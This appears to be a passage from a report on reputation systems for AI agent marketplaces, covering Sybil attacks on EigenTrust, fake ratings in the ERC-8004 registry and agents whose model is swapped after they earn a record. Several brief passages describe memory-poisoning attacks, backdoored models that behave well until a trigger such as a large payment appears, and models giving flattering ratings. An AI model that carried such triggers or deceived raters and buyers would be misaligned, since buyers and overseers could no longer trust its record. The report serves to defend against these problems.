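| Honest ratings | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | none |
| C adds fakes | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| C adds fakes, but A has never rated C | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| C adds fakes and is pre-trusted along with A | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Under EigenTrust, C gains no more from a thousand fake identities than from one. A ring of fakes gets no trust at all if none reaches it from outside. Pre-trusted agents make this possible. If the starting trust were spread evenly over all identities, C could register a thousand fakes, and together they would hold over 99% of the trust.

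But C still overtakes B in the second row, because the ring keeps the trust that A gives C, whereas an honest seller would pass it on. Cheng and Friedman's result doesn't apply to EigenTrust, which is not symmetric because it treats pre-trusted agents differently, but EigenTrust is still not Sybil-proof.

Whoever picks the pre-trusted agents has great influence over the scores. In the last row, one bad choice gives C four times B's score. An honest but careless choice can also do damage, since every good rating that A gives a cheat passes trust into the ring. An honest seller that no trusted agent has tried scores zero, just like the fakes. Stannat and colleagues say EigenTrust isn't fully distributed because it depends on these chosen agents.

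EigenTrust scores are shares of a fixed total, so B's 0.31 does not mean B has a 31% chance of doing good work. A buyer agent can use the scores to choose between sellers, but it needs other evidence to decide whether even the best seller passes the 0.77 threshold.

### What the remedies cost and whom they exclude

Every remedy makes extra identities either more expensive or less useful, and each has some cost for honest participants.

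| Remedy | Cost to honest participants | Whom it tends to exclude | How a cheat gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | The fee | Small or short-lived businesses | By committing a fraud worth more than the fee |
| Verified operators | Paperwork, and often privacy | Operators without accepted documents | By using shell companies or borrowed names |
| Ratings tied to payments | Any commission on the payment | Sellers who work for free or take payment elsewhere | By paying itself |
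| Limits on each rater's influence | Genuine praise counts for less | Sellers with no link to trusted raters | By doing good work for a few trusted raters |
| Probation | Cheap or unpaid work at the start | Sellers who can't afford to wait | By putting many identities through it at once |

An **entry fee** is hard to set because some operators have far more money than others. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters a hundred times less to the rich players than to the poor ones, so a fee that deters the rich keeps the poor out. They argue that, in general, the best available fee will often exclude some participants and still fail to deter the wealthiest. A seller charging 5.5 cents per address lookup would need more than 1,800 sales for its revenue to match a $100 fee. A refundable deposit would be easier on honest sellers, but somebody would have to decide who cheated.

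**Verifying operators** doesn't require publishing their names. Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which a certifier issues to each person only once per marketplace. The applicant creates a new key, disguises it mathematically and signs the request with their real identity. The certifier checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the disguised key without being able to see the original. The applicant removes the disguise and has a certified pseudonym that the certifier can't trace to them, unless so few people apply that the timing reveals the link.

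In the model, this restores full cooperation because buyers no longer need to punish newcomers who have such an identifier. For AI agents, a single identifier would have to cover the operator and all its agents, or an operator could get a new one for every copy. The identifier hides the operator's legal name, so it would not help the company that lost $200 recover the money in court.

Tying ratings to payments prevents fake ratings only if each payment costs the cheat money they don't get back. At the network fees Ling and colleagues estimated for x402, a thousand payments would cost about $2.60, and the facilitator, not the cheat, would pay that. If a marketplace took 10% of each $200 job, a fake review would cost $20 and a fake record of 18 good jobs would cost $360, which is enough to discourage a $200 fraud but not a $2,000 one.

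A marketplace can use max-flow to **limit a rater's influence**. If it calculates the flow to all raters together, a thousand fake raters have to share the 5 units of trust that honest agents gave the cheat. A fixed limit for each account would do little, because the cheat could open more accounts.

**Probation** is a weaker test for software than for people. A person gives something up by waiting three months, but an operator can leave a thousand identities waiting at almost no cost, so each identity should have to do some work. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, suggest sandboxed or demonstration tasks, or higher deposits for newcomers, and say the right balance is still unknown. A company could test a new data-cleaning agent on an invented customer list whose duplicates it already knows. Friedman and Resnick found that limiting newcomers to small dealings is less efficient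 than having them pay dues to established members, who then gain part of what the newcomers lose.

Verifying operators looks like the best value for $200 jobs. One check covers all of an operator's agents, and a buyer that hands over its customer list wants the operator's legal name anyway. For 5.5-cent lookups, even a cheap check may cost more than a buyer could lose, at least until a seller uses its record from those lookups to win larger jobs.

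### Collusion, retaliation and inflated ratings

Real customers can also give misleading ratings. The eBay sellers of the fake $135,805 painting had praised one another. Agents could do the same, or a seller could bribe whoever checks its work. Chishti and colleagues recommend assigning verifiers at random and using independent cross-checks for important tasks. If a tenth of the verifiers are corrupt, three chosen at random will all be corrupt about one time in a thousand. But if the seller can fill nine-tenths of the pool with fake verifiers, it will control all three 73% of the time.

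Fear of retaliation keeps some honest complaints out of the record. In 1998, eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged users to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because users feared getting the same in return. One buyer told Friedman and Resnick that after a mix-up, the seller sent him a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. Sellers had good reason to avoid negative comments, since two early studies that Friedman and Resnick cite suggest that these lowered prices for at least some kinds of goods, while positive comments had no clear effect.

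Ratings drift upwards. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and that much of the rise in ratings comes from laxer standards rather than better service.

Inflated ratings can mislead a buyer agent. If customers reported four out of five bad jobs as good, a seller that does good work only half the time would have 90% good ratings and pass the 0.77 threshold. A buyer that knew how lenient the customers were could raise its threshold to about 0.95. But sellers' ratings would now be much closer together, so the buyer would need a longer record to tell them apart.

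Software agents may not rate honestly, even though they don't find complaining awkward. An operator can program a seller agent to retaliate with a bad rating against every customer who complains. Language models also tend to tell others what they want to hear, as Hu and Rong note, so they may give generous ratings even without the threat of retaliation. A marketplace can reduce retaliation by publishing both sides' ratings at the same time.

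A marketplace could also pay raters for honesty, but it can't simply reward them for agreeing with each other. In an example from Loiseau, a seller is equally likely to be good or poor, and customers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good seller and 45% of the time with a poor one. A customer who has a bad experience should still expect the next customer to have a 54% chance of a good one. If the marketplace paid for agreement, the unhappy customer would therefore expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

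The "peer-prediction" method treats each rating as a forecast of another customer's rating. For example, a report of "good" might count as forecasting a 71% chance that the other customer will report "good", and a report of "bad" as forecasting a 54% chance. The marketplace then scores the forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other customer reported. If the other customer is honest, an unhappy customer can expect a higher average score for telling the truth (−0.69) than for lying (−0.76).

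If everyone else always reports "good", however, a rater does best by doing the same. Loiseau considers this outcome less likely than honest reporting. It seems more likely among AI agents, because one operator may control many of the raters, and raters that run on the same model may all settle on "good" without agreeing to.

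## A public agent registry in use: ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for registering and rating AI agents. Because its records are on public blockchains, it is easier to study than a marketplace where the company in charge keeps the records and outsiders can rarely count the fake ratings. It went into use on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May. It reports 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings, and concludes that buyers can't rely on the ratings as they stand.

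### The three registries

Each registry is a smart contract, with one copy on each blockchain.

| Registry | What it stores | Who may write to it | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for each agent, its owner, its payment wallet and a link to a file describing it | Anyone may register an agent, and its owner may then update the entry | Checking that the description is true and the service works |
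| Reputation | A number, up to two tags naming what it measures, and whether the reviewer has withdrawn it | Any wallet except the owner's and those the owner has authorised | Deciding which reviewers to believe and how to score the agent |
| Validation | A request to check some work, and an answer from 0 to 100 | The agent's side makes the request, and the validator it names answers | The method of checking, and any penalty for a false answer |

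To list its data cleaner, TidyRows would register it and receive an NFT, a unique digital token that its owner can transfer. TidyRows would also publish a file that describes the agent and gives the address of its A2A card. After a job, a customer could submit a rating of 95 with the tag "quality", and perhaps a link to a longer review with proof of payment. The customer can withdraw the rating, but it stays visible. Anyone can attach a reply, so TidyRows could answer a complaint by showing that it gave a refund.

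The validation registry was not running on any of the three blockchains during the study. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, reports that the other two registries had reached more than 20 networks by September. The designers had withdrawn the validation registry to rework it with specialists in secure hardware. For now, a buyer can look up an agent's identity and ratings, but the official registries hold no independent checks of its work.

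### How the design changed before launch

The main change was in who could rate an agent. In its first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed that customers publish their ratings in files on their own websites. The blockchain would record only that the seller had authorised a customer to give feedback.

That draft identified agents by web domain, which the smart contract could not verify. A participant in the public discussion thread *ERC-8004* pointed out that anyone could register somebody else's domain first and lock out its owner. Numbered tokens later replaced the domains.

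An intermediate version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, moved the ratings onto the blockchain as scores from 0 to 100. A customer still needed the seller's signed permission to submit one. This kept out strangers, but a seller could sign permissions for as many fake customers as it liked and refuse to sign for a customer who seemed likely to complain. Elsewhere in the *ERC-8004* thread, one of the designers explained that they had deliberately made permission irrevocable because sellers would otherwise withdraw it after every bad rating.

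Some developers suggested in *ERC-8004* that the designers drop the permission requirement, since it didn't stop fake customers and made honest feedback harder to give. The deployed version has no such requirement. It also accepts any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, instead of only 0–100. Sellers can no longer block criticism, but a rival can now post false criticism without hiring them.

### Many registrations, few working agents

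Few registered agents appear ready to use. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and at least one declared service, roughly 12,000 agents in total. The number that work is probably lower, because a declared service may not respond to requests.

On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a file, and on Base, 37% have none. Most owners who add a link after registering do so within a day, so few of the remaining agents are likely to get one. On BNB Smart Chain, 83% of agents have a valid file, but many of the files are copies. One description of a trading agent, with little changed except the name, accounts for 49,187 registrations, more than a quarter of the total across the three blockchains.

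More than 13,000 of Ethereum's 32,343 agents were registered on the first day. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000, apparently all from that day, so it is mainly a record of the launch rush. Many owners also registered agents in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total.

Bulk registration can be honest. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Reserving an identity before an agent is ready is also reasonable. But a buyer agent searching for a data-cleaning agent has to sort through these entries, and the standard has no agreed test for whether an agent is live.

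Registrations have continued to grow, and Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities in later data. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it, and found that the rating met none of them.

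All the ratings in the average should measure the same thing on the same scale, but ERC-8004 lets reviewers choose the number and the tag that labels it. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* includes tags for success rate in percent, response time in milliseconds and revenue in dollars. Averaging two of its examples, an 89% success rate and a response time of 560 milliseconds, gives 324.5. A slower agent would score higher on this average.

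A buyer can filter ratings by tag, but reviewers use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, some used the tag "review" for marks out of 5 and others for marks out of 100, so 5 out of 5 counts for less than 20 out of 100. Even if everyone used the same scale, a score of 90 wouldn't mean a 90% chance of good work.

Scores for the same agent on different blockchains hardly agree. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05. This low correlation is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because nearly all the agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, leaving little variation to compare.

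A few false ratings also shouldn't be able to move a score very far. The registry's built-in summary is a plain mean. Suppose TidyRows has ten ratings that average 80 and wants to reach 90, the level that Xiong and colleagues use as a threshold for trust. If it adds k ratings of 100, the average becomes

(800 + 100k) / (10 + k)

which reaches 90 when k = 10. Even if the maximum rating were 100, TidyRows would need only as many fake ratings as it has real ones. With no maximum, a single rating of 190 is enough, because (800 + 190) / 11 = 90.

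A rival can use the same method to ruin a score. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. However, of the 764 ratings above 100 already on Base, 730 are reports of revenue rather than attacks.

The third condition is that each rating reflects a real interaction. On every blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. These ratings could still be genuine, since a customer may not bother to attach proof of payment, and a monitoring service can measure an agent's uptime without buying anything.

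Xiong and colleagues therefore looked at the payment histories of reviewers on Base. Almost 94% had never made the kind of payment that x402 uses, and these reviewers had written about 95% of the ratings. Some may have paid from another wallet or in another currency. But 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base have no link to a registration file, so customers can't find a description of them or a way to reach them in the registry. Customers probably wrote few of these agents' ratings.

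Finally, changing a score should cost more than anyone could gain from it. The median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. One rating is usually enough, so this is just the network fee for submitting it. The median agent on Base with traceable x402 income had received $0.70, about 259 times the median cost of moving a score past 90 there.

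That comparison is rough, since an agent's past income is not the amount someone could gain by changing its score. Xiong and colleagues also didn't test whether manipulated scores cause buyers to lose money. If buyers ignore the scores, a seller earns nothing by faking them. But a seller hoping to take $200 from a buyer who relies on the scores could fake a good one for almost nothing.

### What a better average can fix

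Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the plain mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest ratings. They would also restrict ratings to a fixed range and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. The limit matters because one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

Suppose TidyRows's ten honest ratings are 76, 77, 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84. The table shows its score after three kinds of attack.

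| Rule | One rating of 190 | Ten ratings of 100 from one wallet | Ten ratings of 100 from ten wallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Mean, with ratings capped at 100 | 82 | 90 | 90 |
| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom tenth | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Median | 80 | 92 | 92 |
| Median, with one rating per wallet | 80 | 80 | 92 |

All the alternatives greatly reduce the effect of one absurd rating, and counting each wallet once also prevents a reviewer from gaining influence by submitting ten ratings from the same wallet. But no rule in the table stops ten wallets from carrying as much weight as ten honest customers. In that case, the median gives TidyRows a slightly higher score than the plain mean.

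Most agents have fewer than ten honest ratings. Agents that have been rated average 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain, so a handful of wallets could control an agent's median rating. Five fake ratings on Base would cost about 1.4 cents, plus a little to set up the wallets. A better way of averaging ratings, such as the median, is useful mainly when buyers can also tell whether the wallets belong to different customers.

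### Who is behind the reviewers?

The registry's only defence against self-promotion is to reject ratings from the agent's owner and the wallets the owner has authorised. An owner can get around this by sending a little money to a new wallet and rating the agent from there.

Xiong and colleagues looked for signs of this. A new wallet normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so they traced who first sent it to each reviewer, who first sent it to that sender, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, including reviewers on different blockchains, and treated each group as a suspected Sybil attack.

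This flagged 73.6% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. These reviewers had written 41%, 96% and 93% of the ratings, respectively. Without those ratings, about 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum would have none left, compared with 72% or 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% or 89% on Base (the paper gives different figures in different places for the last two).

The method could flag honest people. If a thousand strangers buy their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange, and the exchange sends it to their new wallets from a single wallet, the method will treat them as one group. Following the money back through several senders increases the risk, because two reviewers who have never used the exchange may have received money from friends who did. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funding sources but describe no filter for exchanges, whose wallets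 are often ordinary accounts. A platform that pays its new users' first fees could cause the same error. The error may be especially likely on Base, because Coinbase, which launched Base, also runs a large exchange.

The payment records are another reason for caution. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of ratings with proof of payment and the same share of those without it. If most flagged reviewers were fake, one might expect a lower share among ratings with proof. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that the proofs are worthless, since reviewers can enter whatever they like.

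Yet 669 of the 770 ratings with proof of payment on Base refer to real x402 payments. Nearly all of these payments went to one escrow contract, which holds a buyer's money until the seller has done the job. So at least about 600 of the flagged ratings refer to real payments. Either sellers were hiring themselves through the escrow or the method flagged some paying customers.

On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funding source did not behave like independent customers who used the same exchange. They wrote 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, almost three-quarters of all the ratings on that chain. Most of their ratings were exactly 70, and on their busiest day they submitted one about every 14 seconds.

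On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets then never made another transaction. The main funding test excludes smart contracts, so it could miss groups like this one, and the percentages could also be too low.

Even ratings that clearly come from one source aren't necessarily fraudulent. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings usually lowered the scores of agents that also had other ratings, by a median of 9 points. This would be an odd result for paid promotion but might come from an automated rating service that uses many wallets.

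Ethereum's pattern looks more like promotion. The method flagged ratings for 81% of the rated agents there that had a valid file and a declared service, which are the agents buyers would be most likely to hire. When one of these agents had both flagged and other ratings, the flagged ratings raised its score by a median of 15.9 points.

The evidence of mass-produced ratings is therefore strong for BNB Smart Chain and for some groups elsewhere, but it doesn't show that nine in ten reviewers on Base are fake. Repeating the count without known exchange wallets would give a more reliable figure.

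### Why the designers left scoring to others

De Rossi and colleagues, who designed ERC-8004, never presented the plain mean as a finished score. In the first draft, they expected scoring to "likely occur off-chain". In the later text, they acknowledge that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation and say they expect other services to evaluate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the designers and, after hearing back, revised their paper, which now describes the flexible ratings as intentional.

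There are good arguments for this approach. Singh reports that some participants in the early discussion thought a single official score would encourage manipulation and monopoly. Buyers also want different things, so no single formula would suit them all.

The designers also left out deposits and dispute procedures. When someone suggested that agents stake money on one another, another participant replied that many mechanisms were possible and developers could add the ones that suited them. Some have since done so. Later in the *ERC-8004* thread, AgentBond's developers describe a system in which a seller puts up money that goes to the customer if the seller fails.

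The built-in summary has one protection, requiring a buyer to list the reviewers whose ratings it wants to count. This works well for a buyer that already knows some honest reviewers, but a new buyer doesn't know any and faces the same problem as a marketplace choosing EigenTrust's pre-trusted members.

Outside scoring services could fill the gap, and a few exist. Quicknode (2026) runs a website where users can explore the registries and see agents ranked by its own formula, and a project called Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base. Such services can discard suspicious ratings, but they can't easily recover information that reviewers never supplied, such as whether they had bought anything. Smart contracts also can't consult an outside service as easily as they can read the average on the blockchain, which the designers included for other contracts to use.

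### Six proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

1. Define a single test for whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it from searches.
2. Give each tag a fixed unit, a permitted range and a direction, and create one standard tag for overall quality.
3. Replace the plain mean with a summary that limits the effect of extreme ratings and repeat reviewers.
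4. Require each rating to refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment, or at least show how many do.
5. Make ratings cost more as their influence grows, for example through a deposit that the reviewer loses if a dispute shows the rating was false.
6. Provide a standard filter that groups reviewers by funding source or verified identity and limits each group's influence.

The first two would place little burden on honest users and would make registry entries easier to search and compare. Some developers have already made similar changes to their own versions. One, Nuwa, limits ratings to between 0 and 100.

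Requiring proof of payment would remove many baseless ratings, but sellers could still pay themselves. The requirement could also exclude honest customers. A developer in the discussion thread describes companies that have a regulated custodian hold their payment keys. The payment then comes from the custodian's wallet, so it doesn't match the agent that hired the seller.

A companion proposal, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), describes an escrow in which the buyer deposits the price, the seller submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the job is complete. An ERC-8004 rating could refer to that decision, which would be better evidence than a receipt if the evaluator is independent. However, TidyRows could still hire itself and use another of its own wallets as the evaluator.

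Deposits would make fake ratings more expensive, but they would also discourage honest reviewers, who usually gain nothing from leaving a rating. The deposit would have to be large enough to deter a seller hoping to steal $200 and small enough that a customer who only wants to report a bad file would still pay it.

The sixth recommendation has the same weakness as the study's own method. Treating an exchange as a single funding source limits all its customers to the influence of one group, but ignoring exchanges lets a cheat fund fake wallets through one. Grouping reviewers by verified identity avoids this problem but requires someone to verify them.

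In September 2026, Singh still described ERC-8004 as a draft under which almost any wallet could rate any agent. For the $200 job, the buyer agent could use the registry to find TidyRows, but it should count only ratings from reviewers it has some other reason to trust. If it knows of no such reviewers, it should ignore TidyRows's average rating and keep its estimate at 0.50, the same as for a seller with no record.

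## When an agent changes after earning its record

Suppose TidyRows has done 20 good jobs and every rating is honest. The beta formula puts its reliability at 0.95. Its operator then replaces the model with a cheaper one that gets only half its jobs right. The agent keeps its name, key, web domain, ERC-8004 number and record. If good and bad jobs alternate, the estimate stays above 0.77 for about 15 more jobs, during which customers lose a total of about $1,050. Forgetting old results would shorten this period but not eliminate it.

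Hu and colleagues call this "config-swap laundering", and it is one of their reasons for concluding that reputation can't work for agents built on language models. It can happen without the operator intending it, because a seller that rents its model from a cloud provider can receive a new version without notice.

### The case against reputation

According to Hu and colleagues, reputation works only under eight conditions:

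- The seller keeps the same identity.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
- It deals with the same community repeatedly.
- Both the seller and the community remember what happened.
- Others can observe its behaviour or get reliable reports of it.
- It suffers when its reputation does.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others see what happens to it and learn from that.

They argue that people meet these conditions fairly well because human bodies persist, feel pain and can't be copied. Four features of language-model agents prevent them from meeting the same conditions.

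An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory separately, and each change can alter how the agent behaves. Most identity schemes cover only what Hu and colleagues call the "container", such as a wallet or a web address.

An agent's persona also shifts, since it depends partly on the text in the prompt. In one study, assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. The persona can also drift during a long conversation even if nobody changes anything.

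Using a model doesn't alter its weights, so an agent remembers a lesson from one job only if the surrounding software saves it. The operator can delete these saved memories, and outsiders can add to them. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents 98.2% of the time, using only ordinary queries. They also imagine a "virtual jail", in which text in an agent's context describes its punishment. The agent may write a convincing apology, but it loses the lesson when somebody clears the context.

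Because agents are easy to copy, whitewashing and Sybil attacks take little effort. A rival could also use the answers from TidyRows's agent to train an imitation, modify it, and benefit from the resemblance.

Hu and colleagues compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, where one name may cover several personality states that behave differently. They conclude that designers should constrain and monitor agents instead of rating them.

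### Informing buyers and deterring sellers

This argument is weaker against using reputation to inform buyers than against some other uses. A record can inform buyers as long as it describes behaviour stable enough for old jobs to predict new ones. Reviews help people choose a washing machine, even though a bad review can't motivate the machine to work better.

Hu and colleagues answer a similar objection by noting that ordinary products are materially stable and have manufacturers who are liable for defects, whereas an agent can change silently. That is a good reply, but it implies that the problem is hidden changes rather than the lack of a body. If buyers always found out when TidyRows replaced its model, its 20 good jobs would be useful evidence for as long as it kept the same one.

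Some variation in behaviour is tolerable too. If the agent's persona drifts and spoils one job in ten, about a tenth of the jobs in its record will be bad. A record is much more misleading if the agent can tell which jobs matter. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models behaved well until a trigger appeared, and safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. A $200 price could be the trigger for an agent with a long record of 5.5-cent jobs.

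Deterrence requires someone who minds losing business, but that can be the operator. The agent may not care about its ratings, but TidyRows Ltd loses sales when they fall, and its staff remember why and can restore the old model. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works for today's commercial services, which have identifiable companies behind them.

### When responsibility thins out

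They don't expect this to last. As agents hire other agents, the human nominally in charge may take the blame for something they neither understood nor controlled. Some agents may have nobody in charge, because another agent created them or their owner abandoned them while they were still running. A bad rating for such an agent would have no consequences for any person.

Buyers partly determine how common such agents become, because they can refuse to give a $200 job to an agent that names no operator. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. If TidyRows passed the German addresses to a subcontractor that ruined them, the customer could claim from TidyRows without having to find the subcontractor, though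 TidyRows would need enough money to pay.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. AI agents would run it, but humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership. A managing agent would hold the master key and could give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. Banks and customers would check the agents' signatures. Any act with a valid signature would count as the corporation's own, so it couldn't blame a rogue sub-agent.

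Disclosing an agent's owner gives the agent what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, a link from each of its actions to a responsible human. They think this is not enough, because owners can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They ask readers to imagine a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees committed murder.

They therefore also want "thick" identity, meaning a lasting agent with coherent goals that itself responds to penalties. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the agents running an A-corp would have reason to avoid expensive lawsuits and to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that shared control carelessly would tend to run out of money.

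An A-corp would keep its debts and its name when it replaced a model, which helps with deterrence, but a buyer couldn't tell from either whether the new model can clean data. Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose only what they had invested. An A-corp with $50 left can't refund $200, although courts can sometimes make owners pay if they gave a company too little money to meet its obligations. The prediction that an A-corp's agents would protect its funds rests mainly on economic reasoning about how capable AI systems will behave.

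### Narrower records, and an experiment

Tomašev and colleagues would keep reputation but limit what it covers. They distinguish reputation, an agent's public record, from trust, the private standard that a buyer sets for a particular job. They suggest replacing a single score with signed credentials for specific skills. Agents with weak records would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with strong records would have more freedom. An agent whose reputation suddenly dropped would immediately lose its permissions, as would any agents it had passed them to.

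Chishti and colleagues propose keeping a separate record for each kind of task and giving more weight to recent work and to thoroughly checked work. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, plus 10 security audits that only automated scanners checked. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and human experts confirmed 85% of the audits as successful. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, their system would choose the second agent despite its shorter record. They report no experiments, and nobody has yet worked out how much more an expert's check should count than a scanner's. Such records alone also can't reveal that someone has secretly changed an agent's model.

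Experimental evidence suggests that reputation can influence language-model agents. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called RepuNet on 20 agents, some with selfish personas and some with cooperative ones. The agents rated one another after each encounter, gossiped, and decided whom to deal with again.

| Scenario | Cooperation with RepuNet | With gossip but no reputations | With neither |
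|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, where cheating always pays the individual more | 93% | 46% | 9% |
| Voluntary energy saving | 85% | 29% | 19% |
| Investing money with another agent | 98% | 26% | 17% |

Half the agents in the prisoner's dilemma had selfish personas, so a rate of 93% suggests that most of these cooperated too. This counts against the idea that fixed weights make agents insensitive to reputation. The agents acted on saved reputations, which changed while the weights stayed the same. The instructions to assess their own reputations as well as other agents' may have contributed to the effect.

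Hu and colleagues reply that RepuNet succeeded because the experiment had permanent identities, stable configurations and no attackers, unlike an open market. They are right that no agent could return under a new name and no operator replaced a model halfway through. Ren and colleagues ran each scenario five times with GPT-4o mini, a small model. They tried two other models only in the prisoner's dilemma and got similar results. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, which would be a weakness in a market that depends on complaints. Still, the experiment suggests that reputation could work among language-model agents if a designer could supply the conditions that open markets lack.

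Two of the three critics, Hu and Rong, held a milder view in November 2025. They recommended reputation as one layer among several, useful for ranking sellers or deciding how often to check their work, but "never a single gate". They advised reassessing an agent when it gets new model weights or a new owner, and putting it on probation after a major update. They kept some of this view in their later paper with Van Kleek, where one proposed safeguard is to reset an agent's reputation whenever its configuration changes. A reset makes sense only if the reputation was worth something before the change.

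### Making changes visible

A buyer can use TidyRows's 20 good jobs as evidence only if it knows which configuration did them. TidyRows could publish a hash of its configuration, meaning its model version, instructions, tools and settings. If each rating included the hash at the time of the job, buyers could see which jobs came from the software they were about to hire. Hu and colleagues call this link between identity and software "configuration binding".

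A complete fingerprint has to cover many components. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes a way to prove how a model produced an answer, covers the model's weights, the method of splitting text into pieces, any hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each next piece of text. Computing a fingerprint takes little time, at least for tools. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which ties an agent's credential to its tools, reports that hashing a list of 100 tools took about 52 millionths of a second.

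A seller that rents its model usually can't see the weights, so it depends on the provider to report changes. The published fingerprint is only the seller's claim about what it runs, unless something like secure hardware attests to it.

TidyRows should also announce each change, including a change of owner, before accepting another job. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, so a fraudster could buy TidyRows's identity and its 20 good ratings, then leave the software unchanged until the first large payment arrived.

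### What to do with the old record

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that when a provider changes the model behind an agent, all earlier evidence should expire and the agent should prove itself again. This rule would protect buyers but burden honest sellers. After every upgrade, TidyRows would have to give about $102 in discounts before it could charge $200 again. To avoid that loss, it might delay security fixes or make them secretly.

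A partial discount makes better use of the evidence. Suppose the buyer agent thinks there is a probability c that the new configuration is as good as the old one, and otherwise knows nothing about it. Its estimate is then

0.95c + 0.50(1 − c)

which passes 0.77 when c is above about 0.6. If c is 0.5, the estimate is 0.73 and the buyer agent should refuse to pay $200. One good job by the new configuration would raise the estimate to 0.86, partly because the success makes it more likely that the new configuration matches the old one. A seller with no record needs three good jobs to pass.

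After an agent changes, its first job could be a test on an invented customer list, the same test a new seller would take. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) uses a similar rule in a simulated labour market, where an agent that retrains takes a benchmark and the result counts towards its public reputation.

Resetting the whole record would also weaken the deterrent against misconduct. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of agents that can abandon their identities, compares keeping a name after misconduct with taking a new one. An agent that keeps its name gets a lower score but retains much of the credit for its long history, while one that takes a new name loses both its score and that credit. If a model upgrade erased the history anyway, an agent with bad reviews would have less reason to keep its name.

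Buyers could avoid this by keeping two records. One would describe the configuration and count for less whenever the configuration changed. The other would cover the operator for as long as it existed, including how its past upgrades turned out and whether it announced them. TidyRows then couldn't escape its bad reviews by installing a new model. A hidden change would also put the operator's record at risk, which might cover years of work and several agents.

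### Catching unannounced changes

Some sellers will hide their changes, so buyers or marketplaces also need to monitor for drift. They can send an agent the same tasks from time to time and compare its answers. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* tested this on nine models from seven providers, with each model set to vary its answers as little as possible. Simple text comparisons identified the models with a score above 0.87, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. In another of its experiments, three small open models gave noticeably different answers, even to harmless prompts, after hidden backdoors were planted in them.

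*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a similar method for coding agents, comparing their actions and results with samples from known models. It treats a lasting difference as evidence that the provider has switched models, but not as proof of which weights are running.

That method works best when the tester controls the rest of the agent's software, as a developer does with a coding agent on their own computer. TidyRows's customers control none of that software, so if the agent's answers change, the cause might be a new model, a revised instruction or something the agent remembered from an earlier job. Any change is still a good reason to check the next file more carefully. A dishonest seller could also recognise the test tasks and send them to the old model, so the tests have to look like ordinary jobs.

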